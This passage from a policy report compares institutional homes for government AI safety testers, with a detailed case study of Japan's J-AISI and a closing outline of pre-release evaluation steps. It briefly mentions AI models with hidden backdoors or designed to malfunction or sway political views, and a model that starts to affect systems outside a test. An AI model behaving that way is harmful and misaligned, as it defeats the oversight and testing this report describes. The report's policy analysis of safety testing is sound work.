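Article 12 gives the institute its legal basis. A government notice from Smart City Korea (2024) described its purpose as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the dangers of AI. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the act calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate such an institute. This wording seems to protect the institute's function better than its host, ETRI, because the minister could probably designate another organisation without a new law.

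A legal basis also needs to list the right tasks. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (September 2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called for amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use. ITIF also wanted the institute to monitor failures and publish its findings. Its broader complaint was that the law relied on how much computing power a developer had used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

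The act separates testing from punishment only slightly, because the testers at ETRI and the officials who apply the law both come under the science ministry. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists refusing a government inspection among the offences that can lead to a fine, and notes that the ministry promised companies a year's grace before fines begin.

A research institute can offer new testers laboratories, computing equipment and colleagues who understand the subject, so they can start technical work sooner than they could at a newly created agency. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* describes a journalist's visit in October 2026 to the institute in Seongnam, near Seoul, where staff were testing Korean and foreign models for risks to cybersecurity and national security, and for dangerous behaviour by AI agents acting on their own.

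The institute signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 at ETRI's Seoul office. 박 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* that the agreement built on one the science ministry had made with OpenAI in October 2025. It is hard to tell how much ETRI's reputation helped.

ETRI has not solved the institute's recruiting problem. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) counted only six technical evaluators at the institute, compared with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain. The British number may include people with other jobs, since The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the UK institute's entire staff at about 100. Even so, six people cannot test many models in depth.

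The science ministry's priorities explain part of the shortage. Its 2027 budget plan allocates 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure but only 27.4 billion won (about $20 million) to safety and trust. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024 and would be 224 to 1 in 2027, although spending on safety would still rise by 36 per cent in a year. 박 (2026) reports these figures, which a member of parliament obtained from the ministry, in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. A different host would have faced the same shortage with the same money from the ministry.

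Academic incentives are a less visible drawback. Researchers usually build careers on papers and grants, which both require original results. Suppose a company updates its model every six weeks, and testers must repeat the same 200 checks each time. The work could reveal that an update has broken an important safeguard, but a journal is unlikely to publish the checks whose results haven't changed. A research institute that takes on testing should promote people for reliable and timely reports as well as for publications. It should also keep testers away from any AI system their colleagues are developing.

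The American version of this option is a federally funded research and development centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. The federation, a science policy think tank, argues that the laboratory could combine a private organisation's flexibility with a public mission, and that its independence would allow objective analysis. But the laboratory would also support export promotion and help American companies remain the world's trusted suppliers of AI. Testers with those duties could find it awkward to publish a damaging result about an American model.

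### Universities

Reusing an existing body as its AI safety institute did not slow Singapore down. The Digital Trust Centre opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, and the government gave it the role in 2024. Its work includes testing, designing safer models and finding ways to show where AI-generated content came from. The Centre for Future Generations noted that by September 2024 the Singapore centre had already helped to test a leading model for weaknesses, when several newer institutes had produced little.

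A university can recruit people who would not apply for a government job. A professor can spend two days a week on testing without giving up their post, and doctoral students can work on difficult measurement problems. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes joint university appointments, research sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships as ways to attract experts without matching company salaries. Universities already have the contracts and procedures for most of these arrangements.

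Security is harder at a university. Campuses are designed for visitors, and many researchers come from abroad and move on after a few years. Testers who are lent an unreleased model that can write working cyber-attacks need restricted rooms, isolated computers and staff with security clearance. A university can build such a facility, but that takes money and removes some of the openness that attracted researchers.

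One option is to divide the work by sensitivity. A university could develop test methods on public models, and a government laboratory could apply them to secret ones. The two groups would need to exchange staff regularly, because a method that works on a small public model may fail on a much more capable system.

Grants also create uncertainty. Singapore's S$50 million was for setting up the centre, and the Centre for Future Generations could not establish how much remained two years later. A university that depends on a five-year grant may hire testers on contracts that end with the grant, and the best testers will start looking for other jobs in the fourth year. Permanent posts for a small core team would reduce that risk.

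### Promotion agencies

Some governments place testers in or under an agency whose main job is to help the technology industry. Japan did so with IPA, and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is under the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both develops and regulates the sector.

A promotion agency already knows many of the companies. It may have trained their engineers, funded their first products or helped them follow earlier technical standards. Testers who want to know how small firms use AI can ask colleagues at the agency. A guide they write is also more likely to reach the people who should use it.

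The same relationships make criticism difficult. For example, an agency might give a start-up a grant, and months later the agency's testers might find that the start-up's medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses. Publishing the result would protect patients but also make the grant look foolish. Even without an order to keep quiet, the testers can easily persuade themselves that the company deserves another few months to fix the problem.

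A promotion agency is better suited to writing guides and developing test methods than to judging individual products. If it does judge products, its founding rules should give the testers their own budget and stop the officials who award grants from seeing or editing draft findings. The testers' director also needs the right to publish without approval from the officials who promote the industry.

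### Networks of existing bodies

Canada, India and France each spread the work over several institutions, but they organise it differently.

Canada's innovation ministry launched its institute in November 2024. It works with CIFAR, a charity that funds academic researchers, and the National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's own research organisation. Academics can choose long-term questions through CIFAR, while government scientists at the NRC work on what ministers need to know. The Centre for Future Generations considered the budget of C$50 million over five years modest but stable, whereas the US centre depends on Congress for its budget each year.

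India announced its institute in January 2025. A hub under the electronics ministry coordinates universities and other partners, which do most of the technical work. Araujo and colleagues had noticed that Indian discussions of AI focused particularly on health, education and agriculture. A network suits that range of subjects because testing farming advice in Indian languages takes different skills from testing medical software. It is less suited to repeated tests of one advanced model, which require a few specialists to work together every day.

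France launched INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and its security, in the same month, without giving it a new legal structure. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer the institute. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and a government team of data scientists who study digital platforms. Inria and LNE had already created a joint AI evaluation centre in 2024.

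In principle, the French members complement one another well. The cybersecurity agency knows how to handle secrets, Inria has researchers, and LNE has long experience of testing products. Building all this in one new body would take years and would probably draw staff from the same institutions.

A network of institutions can find it difficult to act as one organisation. Suppose a company offers a new model for two weeks of testing before release. If the network has no legal personality of its own, it cannot sign the confidentiality agreement, so a member must. That member's lawyers then have to decide whether colleagues from the other institutions may use the model, and if they take ten days, the testers have four left.

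Responsibility is also unclear when something goes wrong. If the network misses a dangerous fault, Inria may blame the design of the security tests, and the cybersecurity agency may reply that Inria agreed to run them. A written agreement can settle much of this in advance. It should name a member that signs contracts with companies, a person who approves final reports, and a minister who answers questions about them. Members should also commit a minimum number of staff, since each may otherwise put its own projects first.

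### Ministry units

Britain's institute has neither its own legal personality nor a founding statute, yet it has the strongest record of the seven. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with bringing excellent technical staff into government despite paying less than the private sector. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety tests. It released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Indian Express.

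This counts against the view that good testers need a separate agency, but the British institute has had unusual advantages. Its budget is many times that of the US centre, which also sits inside a government department. It had strong support from Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, and the Centre for Future Generations considers that support one reason the institute moved quickly at first. Some of its staff came from the intelligence agencies and already knew how to work with secret material. A ministry that offers ordinary pay, a small budget and little political support should not expect the same results.

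A unit like this has little protection if ministers change their minds. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and focused its work on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. Kore and Dhawan report that the new remit explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. The government may have had good reasons to narrow the work, but it could do so by announcement. It has since assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, although on 30 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. The government also plans to make the institute an arm's-length body.

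Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute's reliance on voluntary access to unreleased models threatens the way it works now. A separate agency would have the same problem unless parliament also gave it, or a regulator working with it, the power to demand models.

### Regulators

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital department, has a unit for AI safety and both tests models and enforces the AI Act. Kore and Dhawan see this arrangement as a direct link between technical evaluation and regulation. A tester who finds a serious fault can take it to lawyers in the same organisation, who can act on it and ask for whatever further evidence they need.

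The office began slowly. More than 100 days after its launch in May 2024, it had not hired a head for its AI safety unit or a chief scientist. Britain's institute had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers by its 81st day, and the US institute had found a head of AI safety by its 74th. The Centre for Future Generations, which made this comparison, suggested that the office concentrate on applying the law and leave scientific risk assessment to a new institution.

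The comparison covers only the first few months and cannot separate the effect of enforcement powers from that of the Commission's hiring procedures. A regulator with freer hiring rules might have filled the posts sooner. Still, the office also had to draw up codes of practice and prepare to enforce a large new law, and a testing team in any regulator will compete with work of that kind. Work with legal deadlines usually takes priority because missing one has immediate consequences.

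The AI Office is also less independent than the word "regulator" may suggest, because it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission wants European companies to adopt AI, so the office's staff answer to superiors who must also consider industrial policy. The office's power to fine companies does not protect its testers from pressure from those superiors.

### A clearinghouse for private auditors

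In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the state organise AI tests by private auditors instead of doing most of the testing itself. No government has yet tried this arrangement for AI. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh describe the plan in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*.

The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. A federal clearinghouse sets minimum standards for AI auditors and accredits the firms that meet them.
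2. AI companies that choose to take part pay fees, which finance the auditors.
3. When a company needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an auditor to it.
4. The government oversees the auditing firms through the clearinghouse.

Assigning the auditors is the most important part of the federation's plan. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The federation compares its plan with independent crash tests and with the accredited firms that audit company accounts. Assigning auditors would go further than the rules for accounts, since listed companies usually choose their own.

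The proposal is partly a response to two US Supreme Court decisions that, Garcia and Siegel Singh argue, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. After *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. If they are right, an American regulator would offer testers less protection than a similar body in a country where ministers cannot dismiss its leaders.

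A federal clearinghouse would only partly avoid this problem. A president who controlled its leadership could influence which firms it accredited or how it assigned them. This influence would be less direct than in a single testing agency, because private employees would run the tests, making it harder for a political appointee to change a result. But a firm that depended on the clearinghouse for all its work would notice which results its leadership wanted and would have an incentive to produce them.

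Voluntary fees are another weakness. The company with the most to hide has the least reason to join, and if it stays out, its competitors pay for tests that it avoids. Congress could make participation compulsory or require it for government contracts. The clearinghouse would also need enough income to accredit firms in its first years, before many companies had joined.

There may not be enough auditors either. The US government's telecommunications and information agency, NTIA, said robust evaluation depends on a supply of qualified auditors and researchers, and wanted more investment in training them. A clearinghouse would spread its money among several firms, which would compete with one another, AI companies and government institutes for the same few experts. It could accredit many firms and still have very few people who can test an advanced model properly.

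Independent auditing has some political support. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reported that state and federal lawmakers had made several proposals by August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, puts the US centre and independent verification under the same title. Anthropic has also called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers seeking out lenient examiners, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so its account of the growing support is not neutral.

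Even if a clearinghouse succeeded, the government would still need its own testers. Someone has to judge whether an auditing firm is competent, and the best check is to repeat some of its tests. Private auditors may also be unsuitable for tests that use classified information about weapons. A country that adopted the plan would therefore still have to choose a host, though perhaps for a smaller team.

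### Scoring the options

A simple scoring exercise can help officials compare hosts. In the following invented example, a government scores a ministry unit, a research institute and a regulator from 1 to 5 on how quickly each could start, how well it could recruit and how independent it would be. The government then totals the scores using two sets of weights.

| Host | Speed of start | Recruiting | Independence | Total with weights of 50/30/20 per cent | Total with weights of 20/20/60 per cent |
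| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry unit | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Research institute | 4 | 4 | 3 | **3.8** | 3.4 |
| Regulator | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.4 | **3.8** |

Each host's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With half the weight on speed, the research institute ranks first with 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.8. If independence gets 60 per cent of the weight instead, the same scores put the regulator first.

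If speed and recruiting have equal weights, the institute and the regulator tie when independence counts for half of the total. The institute wins whether independence counts for 20 or 30 per cent, so officials don't need to agree on which to use. The ministry unit wins only if speed has more than two thirds of the total weight.

The scores need as much attention as the weights. The example gives the ministry unit a 2 for recruiting, but Britain's experience suggests that a well-funded unit could deserve a 4. With the first set of weights, that change alone would raise its total to 3.9, above the institute's. South Korea's experience suggests that a research institute could deserve a lower score. If the institute's recruiting score fell from 4 to 2, its total would be 3.2 and the ministry unit would win with 3.3. Before scoring the candidates, a government should therefore ask each one how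 many testers it has hired, how long that took and what it can pay.

Adding up scores also assumes that a strength can make up for any weakness, which is sometimes false. A host with no secure rooms cannot test a secret model, however quickly it recruits. It is better to set minimum requirements first and score only the hosts that meet them. The regulator in the example may drop out if the government needs results within six months, and the ministry unit may drop out if companies refuse to share models with anyone who takes orders from the industry minister.

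How much weight to give independence compared with speed is a political choice that no calculation can determine. Ministers should make that choice openly, preferably before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick a favourite host and adjust the weights until it wins.

The exercise can also help improve an option. Suppose parliament raised the research institute's independence score from 3 to 4 by giving its director a fixed term and the right to publish. The institute's total under the second set of weights would rise from 3.4 to 4.0, ahead of the regulator's 3.8. The government could then get most of the independence it wanted without waiting for a regulator to build a testing team.

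## How Japan's institute works inside a promotion agency

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is the most complete example of AI testers working inside an agency that promotes industry. The government set it up in February 2024 with a secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), whose original job was to spread the use of information technology. J-AISI spent its first two years mainly on guides, standards and testing tools. In December 2025 the government decided that J-AISI should also evaluate AI models itself, which would require staff and computing equipment it lacked.

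### IPA and its ministers

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, the Japanese legal form for a public body that is separate from its ministry. Its duties come from a 1970 law on information processing. The agency's exhibitor profile at Hannover Messe, a German trade fair, lists its three fields of work as digital infrastructure, digital skills and cybersecurity. Much of this work is routine public service, such as publishing quarterly figures on reported software vulnerabilities, running a talent programme called MITOU and leading exercises in protecting industrial control systems. When IPA changed its English name in 2026, it said that new laws had widened its role, which now includes helping to design rules and supporting strategic technologies.

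Two parts of government share responsibility for IPA: the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. They steer it through a cycle that a 1999 law prescribes for agencies of this kind:

1. The minister sets objectives for a period of three to five years.
2. The agency writes a plan to meet them, which the minister approves.
3. The agency writes a more detailed plan for each year.
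4. The minister grades the results every year and again at the end of the period, when the minister also reviews whether the agency's work should continue in the same form.

The minister also appoints the agency's head. Between these points, the agency manages its own staff and money.

IPA's current period runs from April 2023 to March 2028, so METI set the original objectives before J-AISI existed. A minister can amend objectives during a period, but the agency then has to revise its plan too. Five years is a reasonable horizon for a skills programme but a long one for AI testers, whose priorities can change when a company releases a new model.

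The choice of targets matters more than the length of the cycle, because an agency's managers will try to deliver whatever the minister grades them on. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a funding plan for J-AISI, sets targets of one guide, one risk-assessment tool, three published datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme. IPA could meet all of these without testing any frontier models, the most advanced AI models of the day.

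### How an instruction reaches the testers

IPA's ministers control the host agency, but separate committees set J-AISI's policy. The top committee is a liaison conference of ministries and research bodies. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's AI policy, is its secretariat. Under the conference's charter, the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (2024), members work out the government's AI safety policy together and settle by agreement any procedure the charter does not cover.

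The members are senior, mostly heads of ministry bureaus and research institutes, and they seldom meet. The first meeting, on 29 February 2024, lasted 35 minutes (Cabinet Office of Japan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨*, 2024). The third took place almost 13 months later (Cabinet Office of Japan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨*, 2025).

More of the practical decisions therefore fall to a steering committee of less senior officials and representatives of the research bodies. J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, chairs the committee, which discusses the institute's work programme and reports plans and results to the conference. The committee was to meet monthly, according to the institute's 2024 slides, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*.

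The secretariat inside IPA then does the work. In March 2026 it had six teams, which the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes:

- Strategy and planning deals with ministries, companies and foreign partners.
- Framework writes guides.
- Technology writes technical guides and checks methods.
- Security studies threats to AI systems and coordinates with security specialists abroad.
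- Standards follows the negotiation of international standards.
- Utilisation organises pilot projects with companies.

By July 2026 J-AISI had merged the six into three: planning, evaluation research, and a third that its English overview calls the "Security Team". The Japanese version, Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), calls the third group "safety verification", which suggests a broader role.

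Five partner organisations advise the secretariat and do joint research with it. Four are research institutes: NICT for communications, RIKEN for the natural sciences, NII for informatics and AIST for industrial technology. The fifth is IPA, which also hosts J-AISI.

J-AISI's March 2026 report gives the number of participating ministries and agencies as 12 but lists 13. The institute's July 2026 overview reaches 12 by counting the National Security Secretariat and the National Cybersecurity Office as one, because both belong to the Cabinet Secretariat. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) had reached ten by counting the security secretariat and the cybersecurity office's predecessor separately. Membership therefore grew by three between the 2025 and March 2026 reports, with the addition of the ministries for health, agriculture and land, although the official totals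 rose by only two.

The order to expand J-AISI gives some idea of how long an instruction can take to pass through this arrangement. On 19 December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the AI minister and the METI minister to strengthen the institute. METI had a funding plan in January. From mid-February, officials asked other ministries to lend staff, and during March the Cabinet Office consulted a working group, the research institutes and the ministries. On 7 April 2026, 109 days after the order, about 40 officials met to discuss the resulting draft, Japan's Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The minutes, Japan's Cabinet Office's *第３回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026), record only one thing about the discussion, that those present asked questions.

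A request for one test would presumably need less consultation than a plan to enlarge the institute several times over. But even participants saw shortcomings in the structure. Comments in the March consultation included a request for a regular forum where the partner institutes could speak frankly, and a concern that there was no place to discuss Japan's position in international negotiations.

The Cabinet Office coordinates J-AISI's policy but relies on METI to deliver the institute's funding. Under METI's funding plan, the Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI, which passes it to IPA through its operating grant. IPA then pays private companies to do much of the work.

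### Guides, tools and joint tests

J-AISI published its two central guides in September 2024. One sets out what a developer or provider should consider when evaluating an AI system. The other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would. In March 2025, J-AISI extended the evaluation guide to systems that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide after trying the method on a prototype.

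Companies found the guides hard to apply because few had the expertise to turn general advice into specific test questions and datasets. In September 2025 J-AISI released a test environment that does part of this work, with source code and data free for anyone to adapt. About ten companies then joined a task force to compare the tool with the problems in their own AI businesses. J-AISI planned to start improving it in the financial year beginning in April 2026.

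Other publications cover data quality, known attacks on AI systems and the job of a company's chief AI officer. J-AISI also works with METI to update the *AI Guidelines for Business*, Japan's general voluntary guidance on AI, and they issued a new version in March 2026. More than 30 organisations take part in J-AISI's pilot projects on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard).

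J-AISI's standards work is less visible but may last longer. Its staff act as secretaries for Japan's work on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and help run the national committee that deals with it. They also chaired the committees that drafted Japanese versions of two international standards. One, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that certify a company's AI management. A Japanese company that wants such a certificate for a foreign customer will depend on rules that J-AISI staff helped prepare.

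J-AISI belongs to an international network of ten AI institutes that has run joint testing exercises. Japan and Singapore led the network's first discussion of testing in several languages, in November 2024. The members published reports on their second and third exercises in July 2025. Testing in Japanese is useful because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But these exercises were mainly meant to improve and compare testing methods, which is only a first step towards examining a new model.

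Almost all of this is guidance, or tools that other people can use to run tests. To evaluate a frontier model as the UK institute does, a team has to obtain it, run it on secure computers, try to make it do harm and interpret the results. In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI lacked the staff and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. J-AISI had not looked for hidden backdoors in AI models, or for models designed to malfunction or to influence people's political views. The Cabinet Office attributed this to shortages of people and money, and said that J-AISI had therefore produced only guides for companies.

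The Cabinet Office also said that other organizations produced some of J-AISI's technical output. NII made the datasets for safer Japanese-language models, and other countries received these datasets in J-AISI's name. The electronics company NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful material, and J-AISI published it. This tool appears to be the test environment of September 2025, which is described in J-AISI's report as developed by J-AISI itself.

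The Cabinet Office was arguing for a larger institute, so it had a reason to emphasise what the existing one lacked. "Only guides" is also a little unfair, since J-AISI has worked on standards and joint tests as well. But J-AISI does not dispute the main point, and its own report of March 2026 lists in-house evaluation among its future tasks.

In October 2025, J-AISI and Anthropic agreed to share information on evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where AI technology was going. The Cabinet Office's summary of these activities does not list tests of unreleased models.

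### About 30 people

J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. It had reported the same number in January 2025, although it had since taken on more ministries and subjects. Its report compares its staff size with those of its counterparts abroad. A week later, the Cabinet Office published its own comparison, with a different result for the United States.

| Institute | Japan AI Safety Institute, March 2026 | Japan's Cabinet Office, April 2026 |
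| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | About 30 | 31, including people with another post |
| United Kingdom | About 200 | More than 200, of whom 90 are specialists; target of 300 |
| United States | About 60 | About 30, with a target of 80 (2024 figures) |
| EU AI Office | About 60 | Not given |

The American figures may differ because the Cabinet Office used 2024 information. Its breakdown of the British figure is more helpful, because some reports may give lower totals for the UK institute by counting only specialists.

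J-AISI's headcount also overstates what it can do, since some of its staff have other jobs. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) lists Nimura as both chief researcher at J-AISI and a member of an AI group in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center. Other staff hold posts at RIKEN, and Murakami is still an executive at Sompo Holdings, a Japanese insurance group. Sharing staff let J-AISI start quickly, but a researcher may have to put a test aside when their department at IPA has a deadline.

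J-AISI attributes its difficulty in recruiting partly to a general shortage of AI experts and partly to limits on civil servants' pay and conditions. IPA's employees are not civil servants, but the 1999 law partly explains why civil servants' pay still matters. An agency like IPA sets its own pay scale, but it must take into account civil servants' pay, private-sector pay and its own results. It must also send the scale to the minister and publish it. IPA can pay an AI researcher more than a ministry would, but it must convince lower-paid officials that a large difference is justified.

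Secondments are probably another reason. The Cabinet Office planned to borrow 13 officials for J-AISI, mostly at middle ranks and for one or two years. People who expect to return to a ministry are likely to be paid roughly what others of their rank earn there. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party evidently thought J-AISI had too little freedom over pay. In its urgent proposal for strengthening the institute, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), as reproduced by the Cabinet Office, the party called for J-AISI to be able to hire experts itself, on higher and more flexible salaries than civil servants receive.

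J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information rules and on different computer systems. Suppose a police official and a RIKEN researcher are working together on a report about an AI-assisted cyber-attack. The official may be unable to put the evidence on a system the researcher can open, and the researcher may be unable to install the test software on a police computer. They would have to solve both problems before beginning the analysis.

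The institute also complains that its many layers of governance make it hard to act flexibly and quickly. It made both complaints a year earlier, in almost the same words, and promised a new system for sharing information among its members. Since it repeated the complaints in March 2026, the system seems not to have solved the problem, if it existed by then.

Both problems arise mainly because J-AISI is a network of ministries and institutes with a small secretariat attached, not because of IPA's legal form. Another government could avoid much of the trouble by putting its testers in an agency like IPA and giving them one set of information rules and a single committee. It would, however, lose some of the contact with other ministries that Japan's arrangement provides.

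### From guides to in-house evaluation

J-AISI said in its 2024 slides that it "is not an R&D organization." It would survey research, consider test methods and help to draft standards, while the partner institutes did the research. This was a sensible division of labour for a small team that could draw on RIKEN and AIST. The Cabinet Office later found it a weakness that J-AISI could use the institutes' results but could not direct their work.

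Japan's AI Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, promotes AI research and use and sets no fines. According to an outline from the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ, 2025), the government must write a basic plan for AI and investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures. J-AISI expects to give technical support to investigations under Article 16, such as those into deepfakes or copyright infringement, which gives its analysis more weight than a voluntary guide.

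The first Basic Plan followed on 23 December 2025. It called for fundamentally strengthening J-AISI, which would roughly double its staff immediately and conduct technical evaluations of AI models. Four days earlier, the Liberal Democratic Party had proposed a more ambitious role, in which AI developers worldwide would commission J-AISI to test their frontier models before release. J-AISI would at first rely on other agencies and private firms for the testing, and later do it itself.

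Takaichi set a goal of 200 staff, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by the 2028 financial year. If J-AISI keeps to the roadmap, it will by then have half the staff that the UK institute had in 2025. The roadmap also puts building a test environment before the evaluations, which are to cover subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright.

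J-AISI's funding grew faster than its staff. A supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen for strengthening the institute, compared with 380 million yen in the previous year's supplementary budget. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's comparison, 8.8 billion yen is about £44 million, or two thirds of what the UK institute spends in a year. But supplementary funding isn't permanent, and part of it pays AIST for research on robots that work alongside people. A specialist deciding whether to leave a company for J-AISI would want to know what happens when the money runs out, which is why the Liberal Democratic Party wanted METI and the Cabinet Office to provide a stable grant.

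The cabinet adopted a revised Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, seven months after the first. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) linked the June draft to the growing danger of AI-assisted cyber-attacks and to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The first plan had already asked for a fundamental strengthening of J-AISI. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*, the revision called for a significant strengthening of the institute's capabilities in cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers.

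The table sets the main commitments beside the latest official account of each.

| Commitment | Timetable | Latest official account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.8 billion yen for J-AISI | Supplementary budget for 2025 | In the budget |
| 60 staff | By March 2027 | Hiring under way in April 2026 |
| 13 officials on loan from ministries | April to July 2026 | Requests went out from February 2026 |
| New team structure | None | In place by July 2026 |
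| J-AISI's own test environment | By March 2027 | Planned in April 2026 |
| Evaluations of frontier models | By March 2029 | None among the activities in the July 2026 overview |
| Joint control by the Cabinet Office | Needs a change in the law | IPA still under METI and the Digital Agency in July 2026 |

J-AISI's July overview gives no staff number, so it is unclear how close the institute had come to 60 staff by late 2026, when the deadline had not yet passed. The government had clearly delivered a budget and a reorganisation, but neither is an evaluation. For officials elsewhere who want to copy it, the Japanese model is a tested way to produce guidance and coordinate ministries, but its value for testing frontier models is still unproven.

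### Safety in the service of adoption

J-AISI's stated purpose sounds more like that of an industry agency than a safety body. In her slides for a May 2026 talk, Murakami (村上 2026, *AISIの活動紹介*) said that the institute aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. METI's funding plan likewise lists higher private investment in AI as the intended result of J-AISI's guides, tools and benchmarks.

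The government reasons that Japan uses too little AI and that people will use it more if they can trust it. *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a presentation by a Cabinet Office official, gives survey figures from 2024 in which 27 per cent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 70 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in China. Among companies, 55 per cent used it at work in Japan and 91 per cent in the United States. Japan's private investment in AI was less than a hundredth of the American total.

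These figures show that Japan is behind, but not that doubts about safety are the reason. A small manufacturer might avoid AI because nobody on the staff knows how to use it, and a red-teaming guide would not change that. The argument still holds for some users. A hospital that wants an AI system to summarise patient records needs a way to check that the system does not invent diagnoses. It may wait to adopt the system until somebody provides a safety test, in which case providing the test would also promote the use of AI.

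Promotion and oversight conflict when a test goes badly. In December 2025, Takaichi instructed the METI minister to help strengthen J-AISI and to develop a trustworthy Japanese foundation model for robots (a general model on which companies can build many products). The Cabinet Office also wants J-AISI to evaluate AI for robots. If J-AISI's testers found a serious fault in the Japanese model, they would be reporting on a project of the ministry that sets their host's objectives and grades its results. Japan's former nuclear safety bodies had the same problem.

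So far the conflict has had little chance to appear, because J-AISI's guides contain no accusations against particular companies. It will become harder to avoid if J-AISI takes on the work now planned for it, which includes giving the authorities technical information to keep high-risk products off the market. The Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a neutral public third party, but this is easier to claim while J-AISI has yet to produce an unfavourable result.

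Joint control by the Cabinet Office would reduce METI's influence, but it might not make J-AISI much more neutral. The Cabinet Office is also responsible for promoting AI, so it would have much the same interest in good news about AI as METI. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the chapter on what the government should do has four sections: faster deployment, stronger development, governance, and an "AI-powered society".

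## Getting access to models and passing on the findings

J-AISI will need staff, computers and models that companies have not yet released to run the evaluations it plans. Like any testing body without legal powers, it will have to ask the companies for these models.

### From agreement to publication

A pre-release evaluation by such a body usually involves eight steps:

1. The agency and the company sign an access agreement. Either can walk away, and the government of the company's home country may object.
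2. They settle the scope: which version of the model, which risks and which dates. The company can hold back a version, and the agency's parent ministry can rule out a subject.
3. They arrange security. The company often keeps the model on its own computers and gives the testers a protected connection. Its security staff can refuse to open the connection until the agency has suitable equipment and vetted staff.
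4. The testers run the tests. The company can cut the connection, and the testers should stop if the model starts to affect systems outside the test.
5. The agency sends the company a confidential report. The agency's managers can hold it back if they doubt the results.
6. The company responds. It may fix the faults, dispute the findings or release the model anyway. Only the company can stop the release at this point, unless a government uses powers that the testers lack.
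7. The agency informs the government. A confidentiality clause may limit what it can pass on, and a minister who receives a warning can decide to do nothing.
8. The agency publishes what it can. The company can object to the loss of trade secrets, and security officials to details that would help an attacker. Ministers may also forbid publication, as the US administration did to the US centre in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

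The order can change. If testers find that a model can break into hospital systems, they should warn the government before the company replies.

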